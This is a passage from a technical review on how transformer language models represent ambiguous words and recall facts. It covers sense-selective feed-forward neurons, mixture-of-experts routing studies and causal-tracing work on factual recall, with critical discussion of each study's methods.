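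In this scheme, each cell still has only one value, and the word's sense depends on which cells are active together. The geography cell is also active for other places, so its value can't single out Seattle. The name cell's value would have to favour both "Seattle" and "observatory", and the other cells would then favour either cities or kinds of building. For "archive", a store keyed to the token would hold all the word's continuations, and general topic cells would select from them. A layer could do this without any cell for "archive" in the sense of a compressed file.

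Lee and Vijayan tested a broader idea on six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt gave five worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new question. They looked for directions in the residual stream along which the answer's position was a linear function of the positions of the question word and the separator after it. In the best directions, this function explained 65–99% of the variance in the answer's position, compared with at most 2% after they shuffled the answers.

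In four models, they also altered the vector at the last separator along the three best directions. This changed the answer in at least 70% of trials for most combinations of model and task, but in only 9% for one. Equally large changes along the three worst directions had an effect in at most 25% of trials. This is good evidence that a few directions can carry much of what determines the answer. However, the experiments don't isolate feed-forward cells or include ambiguous words, so the three-cell mechanism remains untested.

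### What feed-forward neurons do at an ambiguous word

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, come closer to a test. They recorded the hidden neurons of feed-forward layers at 407 ambiguous words in nine models, from BERT to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The sentences came from a collection in which people had labelled the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa compared how similar the neurons' activity was in four kinds of sentence pair, and summarised the result as

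$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S(\text{same word, other sense}) - S(\text{other word, same sense})}{S(\text{same word, same sense}) - S(\text{other word, other sense})},$$

where $S$ is the average cosine similarity. A positive value means that sharing a word makes neural activity more similar than sharing a meaning does. The ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer of GPT-2 to 0.29 in the last, and from 0.91 to 0.26 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. It stayed above zero in every layer of every model.

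By this measure, feed-forward activity at "archive" in a text about software would usually be closer to the activity at "archive" in a text about libraries than to that at another word for a compressed file. Near the output, the token still matters more than the sense, but by a smaller margin. The comparison probably understates the role of meaning somewhat, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

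The influence of the word's form is concentrated in a few dimensions. When Ait Hou and Hwa removed 20 of the 3,072 dimensions of GPT-2's feed-forward activity, the average ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.41. After they removed 50, sharing a meaning had a larger effect than sharing a form.

They also looked for individual neurons that distinguish senses. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for a word's two senses differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if they differed by less than half of one. In the 12-layer models, under 1% of neurons in each layer were selective for a given word. With only five sentences per sense, the dataset's minimum, about 1% of neurons could pass this test by chance, so probably not all of the selective neurons really detect senses.

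Separately, and without using the sense labels, Ait Hou and Hwa identified neurons that responded reliably to one word and not to others. Of these word detectors in GPT-2, 67.3% were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. Most are therefore like the token-keyed cell in the three-cell example, which fires at every "archive". Neurons that distinguish a word's senses generally also respond to other words.

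Ablation provides the most direct evidence that the sense-selective neurons matter. GPT-2 favoured continuations that fit the right sense, such as "loan" or "river" after "bank", in 73% of cases on average. On held-out sentences, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activity of sense-selective neurons with its average, which lowered this rate by 8 percentage points. Doing the same to sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point.

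A second experiment, on 53 words in GPT-2, tested each sense separately:

| Neurons ablated | Change in perplexity, first sense | Change in perplexity, second sense |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first sense | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second sense | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The effect on the second sense is large and specific. The effect on the first is weaker evidence, because ablating random neurons changed perplexity slightly more, in the opposite direction. Ablating the selective neurons changed the output distribution 3 to 5 times as much as ablating other neurons in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

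Information about a word's sense also extends well beyond the most selective neurons. On 20 ambiguous nouns in Wikipedia sentences, a classifier identified the sense with 89.8% accuracy using the most selective quarter of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, 88.3% using all of them, and 83.6% using only sense-blind neurons. These results fit distributed storage better than a separate neuron for each sense.

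These results show that feed-forward neurons help GPT-2 use the right sense, but they don't measure how much the feed-forward layers contribute compared with attention. Ait Hou and Hwa found similar patterns in the outputs of attention heads but did not ablate the heads for comparison. Also, a neuron that is selective for the financial sense of "bank" may simply respond to any noun in a text about money. Such a neuron would pass on information about the topic from attention without storing anything about "bank".

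### Comparing the two kinds of layer

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared attention with feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small. They used 1,112 pairs of contexts containing ambiguous words. The word had the same sense in both contexts for half the pairs and different senses for the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the strongest autoencoder feature at the word was the same in both contexts.

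In layer 4, autoencoders trained on the attention output gave different features to different senses of a word more often than those trained on the feed-forward output. Minegishi and colleagues concluded that attention helps tell senses apart. But the attention features did worse on a combined score that also rewards giving the same feature to the same sense. Random features would score almost perfectly on the first measure, because they would differ in almost every pair. The attention features may therefore be responding to any change of context, whether or not the sense changes.

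The comparison also disadvantages feed-forward layers because it considers only the strongest feature. If a layer adds a strong feature for the token and a weaker one for the sense, the test doesn't detect the difference between senses. By the same test, senses separated better from about layer 6 onwards in the residual stream, which includes the output of both attention and feed-forward layers.

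In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained classifiers to recognise whether two words were synonyms, opposites, or a general term and a specific one. In Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 models, the classifiers worked better on feed-forward outputs and the residual stream than on attention outputs. This supports a role for feed-forward layers in choosing a word's sense, but only indirectly, because recognising that "happy" and "sad" are opposites is a different task from choosing a sense of "archive".

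### Where in the network the senses separate

Other studies measure how information about word senses changes with depth, but don't separate it by kind of layer. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that this information peaked around layers 6 to 8 of the 32 in a Llama 2 model. That is soon after the model has finished assembling most words from their pieces. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the token itself best in the earliest layers. They do worse in the middle layers, partly recover later, and decline again near the output.

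*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* reports a similar rise and fall in the distance between senses. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine distance between a word's vectors in two contexts rose from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in middle ones, then fell to 0.17. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern. But the next-token predictions obtained from the two vectors with the logit lens kept diverging up to the output.

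The researchers then replaced the whole residual stream at the ambiguous word with the stream from the other context. When they did this in early layers of GPT-2, about 34% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the other context, compared with 78% in middle layers and 97% in late ones. The late result is almost inevitable, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. The middle-layer result is more informative, because it shows that the vector at the word already contains most of the context that the prediction needs.

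Some of the sentences are poor tests of word sense. One pair, used with all three models, is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The two sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so the causal mask guarantees that the vectors at "pen" are identical too. The study also never compares a word used in the same sense in two unrelated sentences. Its control only reorders the words of one sentence, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", which changes the context much less. Part of the measured distance may therefore come from a difference in context rather than a difference in sense.

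The patches replaced everything at the position, so they can't separate the effects of attention from those of feed-forward layers either. The study's ablations have the same limitation because they set the whole stream to zero at one layer.

### What transformers suggest about polysemy

Philosophers and linguists disagree about how people store words with several related senses. On the sense enumeration view, the mental dictionary lists each sense separately. On the core representation view, the dictionary holds one core meaning per word, which context modifies. On the meaning continuity view, the uses of a word occupy a region of a continuous space, and the word needs no stored core.

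Grindrod argues that transformers combine the second and third views. The starting vector serves as the core, and the vectors after attention can fall anywhere in a continuous region. "Archive" would then have one standing meaning, which each context adjusts. Grindrod claims only that a system that works this way can handle language well, not that people work this way. His argument assumes that a transformer interprets a word by giving it a vector that depends on the context.

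Transformers therefore treat unrelated meanings the same way as related ones. They give "bank" a single core even though its meanings are unrelated, whereas the sense enumeration view is often criticised for treating "book", which can mean an object or its content, like "bank". Grindrod finds the single core for "bank" counterintuitive, but points to evidence from older word vectors that a classifier can detect from a single vector whether a word is ambiguous. The core could therefore record that it stands for several meanings.

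Grindrod places transformers between two views of how context affects word meaning. Radical contextualists hold that a word's stored meaning is not the kind of thing that can be part of what a sentence says, so context always has to turn it into something else. Semantic minimalists hold that words and sentences have stable literal meanings. Transformers start from a stable word meaning, but attention practically always changes it.

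Grindrod argues that the stored meaning is already of the right kind because the starting vectors have as many dimensions as the later ones. This is weak support, since every vector in the residual stream must have the same number of dimensions, even a random one. His better evidence is that words with similar meanings have similar starting vectors, which agrees with the clusters that Grindrod and Grindrod found in RoBERTa.

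Another difficulty is that the later vectors encode more than the word's meaning. In a GPT-style model, the final vector at "archive" is used to predict the next token, so two occurrences with the same sense can have very different vectors if different words are likely to follow. Grindrod's lists of neighbours come from BERT, which is trained to fill in missing words, so its vectors are less likely to replace a word's meaning with a prediction of what comes next.

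Grindrod also sets feed-forward layers aside because context enters through attention. That is reasonable for his question about context, but feed-forward layers could still store separate senses. If some of their cells hold content that the model retrieves only for "archive" in texts about computing, the model has something close to a list of senses as well as a core meaning. The sense-selective neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa found are compatible with such a list but don't establish that it exists. A feed-forward layer may also help produce the core meaning, since GPT-2 small can do without its original starting vectors after the first block.

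### An experiment on "archive"

None of these studies reports separate results for "archive", and the feature for the word in GPT-2 small's embedding table doesn't separate its senses. The closest published example is probably "save" in the study by Minegishi and colleagues. In a context about saving resources, the strongest feature raised the scores of "Save" and "Saving", while in a context about saving data, the strongest one raised the score of "Cache". The results were less clear for "ball" in the sense of a dance, where the top candidates were endings such as "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics".

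A direct test could use a model such as Gemma 2 2B, in which attention runs before the feed-forward layer in each block. Researchers would check that "archive" is a single token, then write many pairs of sentences such as "She opened the compressed archive" and "She opened the municipal archive". The cue ("compressed" or "municipal") has to come before the noun, and the two sentences need the same number of tokens. Researchers would then compare the probabilities the model assigns to continuations such as "file" and "format" with those it assigns to ones such as "building" and "staff".

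The researchers would first copy the outputs of all attention layers at "archive" from the computing sentence into the run on the municipal sentence. If the feed-forward layers respond normally, this reproduces the computing prediction exactly, because the token and its position are the same in both sentences. The researchers would then repeat the patch with every feed-forward output at "archive" fixed at its value from the municipal sentence. The change in preference that remains is the direct effect of attention, and the rest depends on how the feed-forward layers respond at that position. This would still miss some of the feed-forward layers' contribution, such as any processing of "compressed" before attention copies the result to "archive".

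The next step is to separate knowledge about "archive" from a general response to computing. For this, the same cues would also go before control nouns such as "collection", whose meaning changes less between the two contexts. If $f_\ell(w, c)$ is the output of feed-forward layer $\ell$ at noun $w$ after cue $c$, the part that depends on the combination is

$$I_\ell = \big[f_\ell(\text{archive}, \text{compressed}) - f_\ell(\text{archive}, \text{municipal})\big] - \big[f_\ell(w, \text{compressed}) - f_\ell(w, \text{municipal})\big],$$

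averaged over the control nouns. If a layer simply adds one output for the token and another for the topic, $I_\ell$ is zero. If adding $I_\ell$ to the stream in the municipal sentence makes "file" more likely, the layer contributes something specific to "archive" in a computing context. That would be evidence for context-keyed storage, especially if the same vector also worked with cues that the researchers hadn't used to calculate it.

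Researchers could test whether this knowledge is stored in a few cells or many by ablating the cells that contribute most to $I_\ell$, one group at a time. Harm to only the compressed-file sense after removing a small group would suggest a local store, while a gradual decline as hundreds of cells are removed would suggest a distributed one. By the same standard, an autoencoder feature for the compressed-file sense should be active in "compressed archive" but not in "municipal archive" or "compressed collection".

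## Whether expert routing follows the token or its sense

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each position to a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 256 routed experts per layer and uses eight at each position. Researchers can see part of what the layer does with a word, without any patching, by recording which experts process it. They can then check whether the same experts process "archive" in a text about libraries and in a text about software.

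The router is usually a matrix with one row $r_i$ per expert. From the vector $x$ at a position, after attention, the layer computes

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{r_i\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{r_j\cdot x}}, \qquad \mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i\in T(x)} g_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every position, so the routing record covers only part of the layer.

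Because $x$ combines the token's starting vector with what earlier layers have added, every expert's score depends on both. Suppose a layer picks the highest-scoring of three experts. "Archive" contributes 2, 1.5 and 0 to their scores, and a context about software adds 0, 1 and 0. The layer picks the first expert in a neutral text and the second in the text about software, where their scores are 2 and 2.5. If "archive" contributed 4 to the first expert's score, the layer would pick that expert in both texts. A layer can therefore pick the same expert for a token even when context has changed the token's vector a good deal.

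### OpenMoE and routing by token

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report the best-known evidence for routing by token. They trained a family of open models with up to 34 billion parameters, most of which had 32 experts in each expert layer and used two per position. They then counted how often each expert received different kinds of text. Books and code went to much the same experts, and so did different programming languages, though natural languages differed more.

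Single tokens, by contrast, tended to go to the same few experts whatever their context, a pattern Xue and colleagues called "context-independent specialization". The token "ed" went to only a few experts, although it ends both "preferred" and "led", and so did "an", which can be an article or the start of "another". Similar tokens also tended to go to the same expert. The tokens most often sent to one expert included "have", "has" and "had", and those most often sent to another included "can", "will" and "would". These patterns appeared early in training and barely changed afterwards, even when the researchers cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20%. They also saw context-independent specialization in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mistral's Mixtral, whose experts they suspect started out as copies of one ordinary feed-forward network.

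The plots pool all occurrences of a token, so what looks like token-keyed retrieval could also be routing by sense. If "archive" used one expert for record offices and another for compressed files, the pooled plot would still show the token going to only a few experts. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) similarly object that Xue and colleagues never checked in their OpenMoE analysis whether a token keeps its experts when its context changes. They also object that the plots show a single layer, which Xue and colleagues chose because they saw no significant differences between layers.

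### Pairs of sentences with the same word

Later in 2024, Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas tested directly whether context affects routing, in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*. They used Switch transformers, which have an encoder that reads a text in both directions and a decoder that generates text. The router in these models sends each position to one of 8 to 128 experts per layer. For pairs of words, Arnold and colleagues measured how similar the router's probabilities were and correlated this with human ratings of how similar the words are.

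In the encoder, the average correlation was 0.277 for words on their own and 0.379 for words in their sentences. In the decoder, which is closer to a GPT-style model, it rose only from 0.214 to 0.230, and the effect varied by model. Context raised the correlation from 0.283 to 0.376 in the model with 64 experts but lowered it from 0.300 to 0.152 in the one with 32. Only 8% of the pairs consist of the same word twice, so this test provides little evidence about ambiguous words.

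A better test uses Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a target word. Each pair is labeled by whether the word has the same sense in both sentences. For example, "carry" has different senses in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water".

The pairs with the same sense are a necessary control because any two sentences differ in context, and the experts could differ for that reason alone. The test of word sense is therefore whether same-sense pairs share more experts than different-sense pairs. Suppose "archive" shares five of its eight experts between a sentence about a record office and one about a zip file. If it shares seven between two sentences about record offices, the sense may matter. If it also shares five there, the change of sentence is enough to explain the difference in experts.

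Arnold and colleagues found such a gap. In the encoder, it grew over the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and then shrank slightly. It was much smaller throughout the decoder. Words with more dictionary meanings didn't show a significantly larger gap.

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran the test on 1,000 pairs in six generative models, including DeepSeek-R1, two Mixtral models and two Llama 4 models. Because these models have different numbers of experts, they corrected the overlap for chance. If two positions share $o$ experts, and each uses $k$ out of $N$, the score is

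$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones.

In all six models, the overlap was higher when the sense was the same, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the gap was small, at most about 0.06 in any model when averaged over layers. In DeepSeek-R1, where $k$ is 8 and $N$ is 256, a gap of 0.06 would be a little less than half an expert out of eight. Even pairs with different senses overlapped far more than expected by chance.

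The gap was clearest in the middle layers, especially in DeepSeek-R1. It also tended to be wider in larger models, although Llama 4 Scout had a wide gap for its size. The six models also differ in training and number of experts, so there are too few of them to isolate the effect of size.

Olson and colleagues asked each model to define the target word "in this context", wrote the start of its reply, and examined the routing at the point where the reply repeats the word. The whole sentence comes before that point, so the causal mask doesn't hide any cues. The words just before the target are also the same in every pair, which probably accounts for some of the high overlap. But asking for a definition makes the word's sense unusually important to the text that follows, so the gap might be smaller when a model reads "archive" in ordinary text.

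The control also does not separate sense from topic. Two sentences that use "archive" to mean a record office are more likely to share a topic than a sentence about records and one about software. The gap may therefore reflect topic instead of sense, and so may the activity of GPT-2's sense-selective neurons.

In a second experiment, Olson and colleagues kept the sentence and changed the word. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which means nearly the same here, or with "notable", which doesn't. In all six models, the closer substitute shared more experts with the original word. This is weaker evidence for routing by sense in context, because "glorious" and "splendid" probably have similar starting vectors, so a router that responded only to tokens could produce the same result.

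### "Apple" and "bank"

One example is easier to picture but is weaker evidence. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in one about programming, and recorded which experts OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used for it in each. The two occurrences shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers.

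The router equation explains why this should happen. The scores of expert $i$ at two positions differ by $r_i\cdot(x - x')$, so similar vectors get similar scores and usually the same experts. The vectors at the two occurrences of "apple" are most alike near the embedding table, before the layers have added much context. Dissimilar vectors can also get the same experts, if they differ only in directions that don't affect the router's scores.

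Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE's result "arises from insufficient training", but they didn't test this. OpenMoE's checkpoints give little support to that explanation, since the routing of its tokens settled early and then stayed the same through most of a trillion tokens of training. The OpenMoE plots pool each token's occurrences, which could explain at least part of the disagreement even if the models don't differ.

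The "bank" example comes from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026). The paper's model has about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert has a single hidden neuron, so choosing an expert is much like choosing a memory cell. The router picks four experts in each of three rounds, updating the vector between rounds.

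The sets of four experts chosen for "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" shared one expert at each of the first two steps and two at the third. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, was 14.3% at the first two steps and 33.3% at the third. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that routing is "genuinely semantic". However, two random sets of four out of 1,024 would hardly ever share an expert, so even one shared expert suggests that something besides the sense affects routing. The shared experts mostly promote determiners and other function words, which suggests that this other factor is grammar.

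Neither study compares two sentences that use the word in the same sense, so neither shows that sense caused the change. *MoME* (2026) includes such a comparison in its examples for "apple", "bank", "cell" and "python", each of which has two prompts that share a sense and a third with a different one. The prompts that shared a sense favoured the same slots. But these are selected examples, and the router selects slots in an added memory, not feed-forward experts.

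### The token's influence by depth

Hayashi and colleagues provide the most detailed figures by layer. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses eight of 256 routed experts, write 851 versions of a sorting function from the same prompt. They grouped programs that compile to identical machine instructions and compared the experts used at corresponding positions. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity, which would be about 0.016 if experts were chosen at random.

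| Layer (counting from 0) | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 34 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Two occurrences of the same token in different programs share between six and seven of their eight experts in the first layer, and about five in layer 20. The overlap between different tokens rises from about one and a half experts in the first layer to about three in layer 14. One would expect both changes if context gains influence towards the middle of the network.

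In the middle layers, the same token in different programs has more than twice the expert overlap of different tokens, so the figures from Hayashi and colleagues don't support their claim that context "dominates" there. The contexts are also unusually similar, since every program sorts an array. Two uses of "archive", one in a novel and one in a software manual, would probably share fewer experts. In a separate comparison of programs that branched from a common beginning, the overlap for identical tokens fell from 0.578 right after the split to 0.294 after 200 tokens.

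Overlap in late layers is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that while processing the prompt, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts in its deepest layers for an exam question and a history of Wimbledon. The two sets of experts diverged once the model began generating its answer, and removing the standard chat formatting reduced the overlap. If "archive" activates the same experts in both senses in such a layer, the shared token may not be the reason, so the test also needs pairs of unrelated words for comparison.

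*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that lists of tokens explain routing poorly at every depth it tested in gpt-oss-20b. The paper used the 100 tokens each expert processes most often to predict where that expert would be active. The lists scored between 0.28 and 0.32 in five layers from 4 to 20, compared with 0.26 for always predicting "active" and an average of 0.49 for descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features. However, 100 tokens are a small part of the vocabulary, and a very common token may be on several experts' lists. The low scores are evidence against describing each expert with a short list of tokens, but a token could still strongly influence its own route.

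Hayashi and colleagues also cite a study in which Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed the input tokens from the choice of experts with 91.2% accuracy, which suggests that routes contain a great deal of information about tokens. This seems to conflict with *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, which splits the vector at each layer into a part that the router reads and a part that it can't read. In six models, token identity was largely in the part that the router can't read, and the same token, such as a colon, took different paths through the experts depending on its function. Both results can hold if each layer's choice carries a little information about the token and the choices of many layers together identify it.

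Together, the studies suggest that the token largely determines the route in the first layer and that context has more influence by the middle layers, where differences in sense are also clearest. The token still has a strong influence there. Oskin measured a similar pattern in the feed-forward inputs of small models without experts, although in most of those models context became more influential than the token much earlier.

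### Why a route is not a record

The router's choice shows which expert processes a word, but that expert may hold many different things. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted each expert's activity and grouped them by meaning. In a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, each expert's features fell into 11 groups on average. One expert was active both for instructions to a C compiler and for herbs and spices. Two occurrences of "archive" can therefore go to the same expert and activate different content in it.

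In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much they contributed to the layer's output on text from different fields, such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples from the same field shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15–24%. Most of this difference remained when they counted only tokens that occur in all the fields, and routing alone could not account for it. Context therefore affects which neurons are active as well as which experts are selected. However, they compared whole fields, so their results don't separate the senses of a word.

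Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a chosen expert can also contribute very little, because the vector it returns may be close to zero. They therefore rank examples by the size of the expert's output. In their account, experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such a task depends on both the token and its surroundings.

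Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, compared the experts chosen in six models with alternative sets that receive similar amounts of text. The alternatives typically left about 1.3 times as much of each vector unexplained. In this study, "token" means the vector at one position, which already includes context. The result shows that routers choose suitable experts for that vector, but it would be the same whether "archive" always had one route or had a different route for each sense.

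Researchers have to intervene on an expert to find out what it stores. Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the output vector of an expert that promotes place names. The probability of place names fell by 46% on prompts about geography and didn't change on control prompts. Their model has only one neuron per expert, so the route and the content nearly coincide. In a large model, an expert has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and finding the ones that respond to "archive" is the same problem as in an ordinary feed-forward layer.

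## How facts about a named thing are recalled

A model that correctly completes the prompt "The Internet Archive was founded by" continues with "Brewster", for Brewster Kahle. For "The National Archives is located in", the correct continuation is "Washington", or "Kew" in a British text. Both names end in a form of "archive", but that word alone is not enough to determine either answer. The model first has to combine the words of the name, as with the General Archive of the Indies, so attention has to carry information about "Internet" to the position of "Archive". These prompts are only illustrations, and the experiments below used other names.

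*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* describes a "canonical picture" of recall (2026) that other researchers had built up since 2022. Applied to the first prompt, it has three steps:

1. Attention in early layers gathers the name at its last token, "Archive".
2. Early and middle feed-forward layers add attributes of the Internet Archive at that position, such as its founder and its city.
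3. Attention in later layers carries the requested attribute to the end of the prompt, "by", where the model predicts the next token.

In this prompt, the causal mask prevents the position of "Archive" from attending to "was founded by", which comes later. The feed-forward layers there get no information about which attribute is needed, so they have to add several.

### Causal tracing

The account began with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the starting vectors of the name, which usually spoils the answer, "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector $h$ to its value from the normal run. If $o$ is the correct answer, the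 indirect effect of $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noise},\,h\text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o).$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, could complete. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Late vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that position.

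The researchers compared feed-forward and attention layers by restoring the outputs of about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one layer's output had almost no effect. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

They also restored a vector at the name's last token while holding all feed-forward outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer still did. The early vector is therefore useful only after feed-forward layers have processed it, and the later vector already includes what those layers add. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead did not have this effect.

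From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that middle feed-forward layers take in an encoded name and output memorised properties of the thing it names. They conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact equally well. Their follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), instead describes several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) as each adding part of the memory.

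Causal tracing cannot fully establish either version. The noise removes the identity of the named thing, so a restored vector may help simply by supplying that identity to later layers. Early feed-forward layers also help combine word pieces into words, so restoring their output could bring back the name without the fact. The method locates where the model processes a name while producing an answer, which may not be where it stores the answer.

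Some individual traces differ from the average. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", and for the maker of "Windows Media Player", it was "Windows". In such cases, part of a name may be enough to retrieve the fact, which is closer to token-keyed storage than the standard account is. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word was "Madame", so the model may have predicted a French city from the French title without having stored any facts about her.

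### What the model adds to the name

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the vector at the end of a name contains, using about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With the logit lens, they listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens at that position and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the named thing, leaving out common words. For "Chromecast", the top tokens in GPT-J included "device", "HDMI" and "Google".

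The share of these related tokens rose with depth to nearly 50%. In the embedding table, averaging the name's token vectors gave a share of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Using the best single token of each name instead gave averages of 19.3% and 28.6%. So the starting vectors contain some associations, but the model adds most of them later.

To find out which layers add these related tokens, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the name's last token. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing early feed-forward layers lowered the share of related tokens by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. This experiment is more direct evidence for the second step than causal tracing, because it measures the added content. However, a word that appears in an article about something is not necessarily a fact about it, and zeroing ten layers may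 also disrupt how the model recognises the name.

For the third step, the researchers blocked attention from the final position of the prompt to other positions. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "was founded by", lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So information from these other words seems to reach the final position before information about the named thing does.

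In 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the final position, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. When attention produced the answer in this way, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute from that vector.

Attention weights may even store part of the association. For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights link one of the name's tokens directly to the answer. Such a head would store a token-keyed fact outside the feed-forward layers. But they calculated the links from the embedding table, whereas the head normally receives a vector that earlier layers have changed.

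### Several weak contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that no single component has to select the right answer. They worked mainly on Pythia-2.8b, using a small set of handwritten prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much it directly added to each candidate answer's score and which words in the prompt that contribution came from.

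Some attention heads rely mainly on the name. They can promote an attribute even when the prompt is about a different one, so a head that extracts sports still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads rely mainly on the words that specify the type of answer, and promote many countries or many sports almost regardless of the name. Mixed heads rely on both. Feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt also promote many answers of the specified type, but don't promote the correct one more than the others.

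A simple sum can still pick out the answer. These scores for the Internet Archive prompt are invented:

| Source of the contribution | "Brewster" | "Wayback" | "Jimmy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the name "Internet Archive" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| the request "was founded by" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The name raises the scores of both the founder and the Wayback Machine, the organisation's collection of old web pages. The request raises the scores of founders in general, including Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia, so only "Brewster" gets a higher score from both.

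Under this account, feed-forward layers add information about the named thing at the end of its name, while much of their direct effect at the end of the prompt depends on the request. Measuring only at the final position would miss the information that earlier feed-forward layers added to the name. Chughtai and colleagues caution that they studied only part of what feed-forward layers do. Early results also suggest that the attention heads responding to the request depend more on the name in larger models.

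The mechanism works in one direction. A model can learn to retrieve "Brewster Kahle" from "Internet Archive" without learning the reverse, which needs an association keyed to the founder's name. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to infer "B is A".

### More than one route to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked how much processing a name needs before a model can answer. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, all with correct one-token answers. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model correctly completes with "German".

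They first looked for the earliest block after which the name needs no further processing. They took the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given block and used them in place of the vectors at all higher blocks. If the model still answered "German", the later blocks' processing at the name was unnecessary. On average, the earliest such block was 4.61 of 32 in Llama and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen, though some facts needed processing up to block 15 or even 20.

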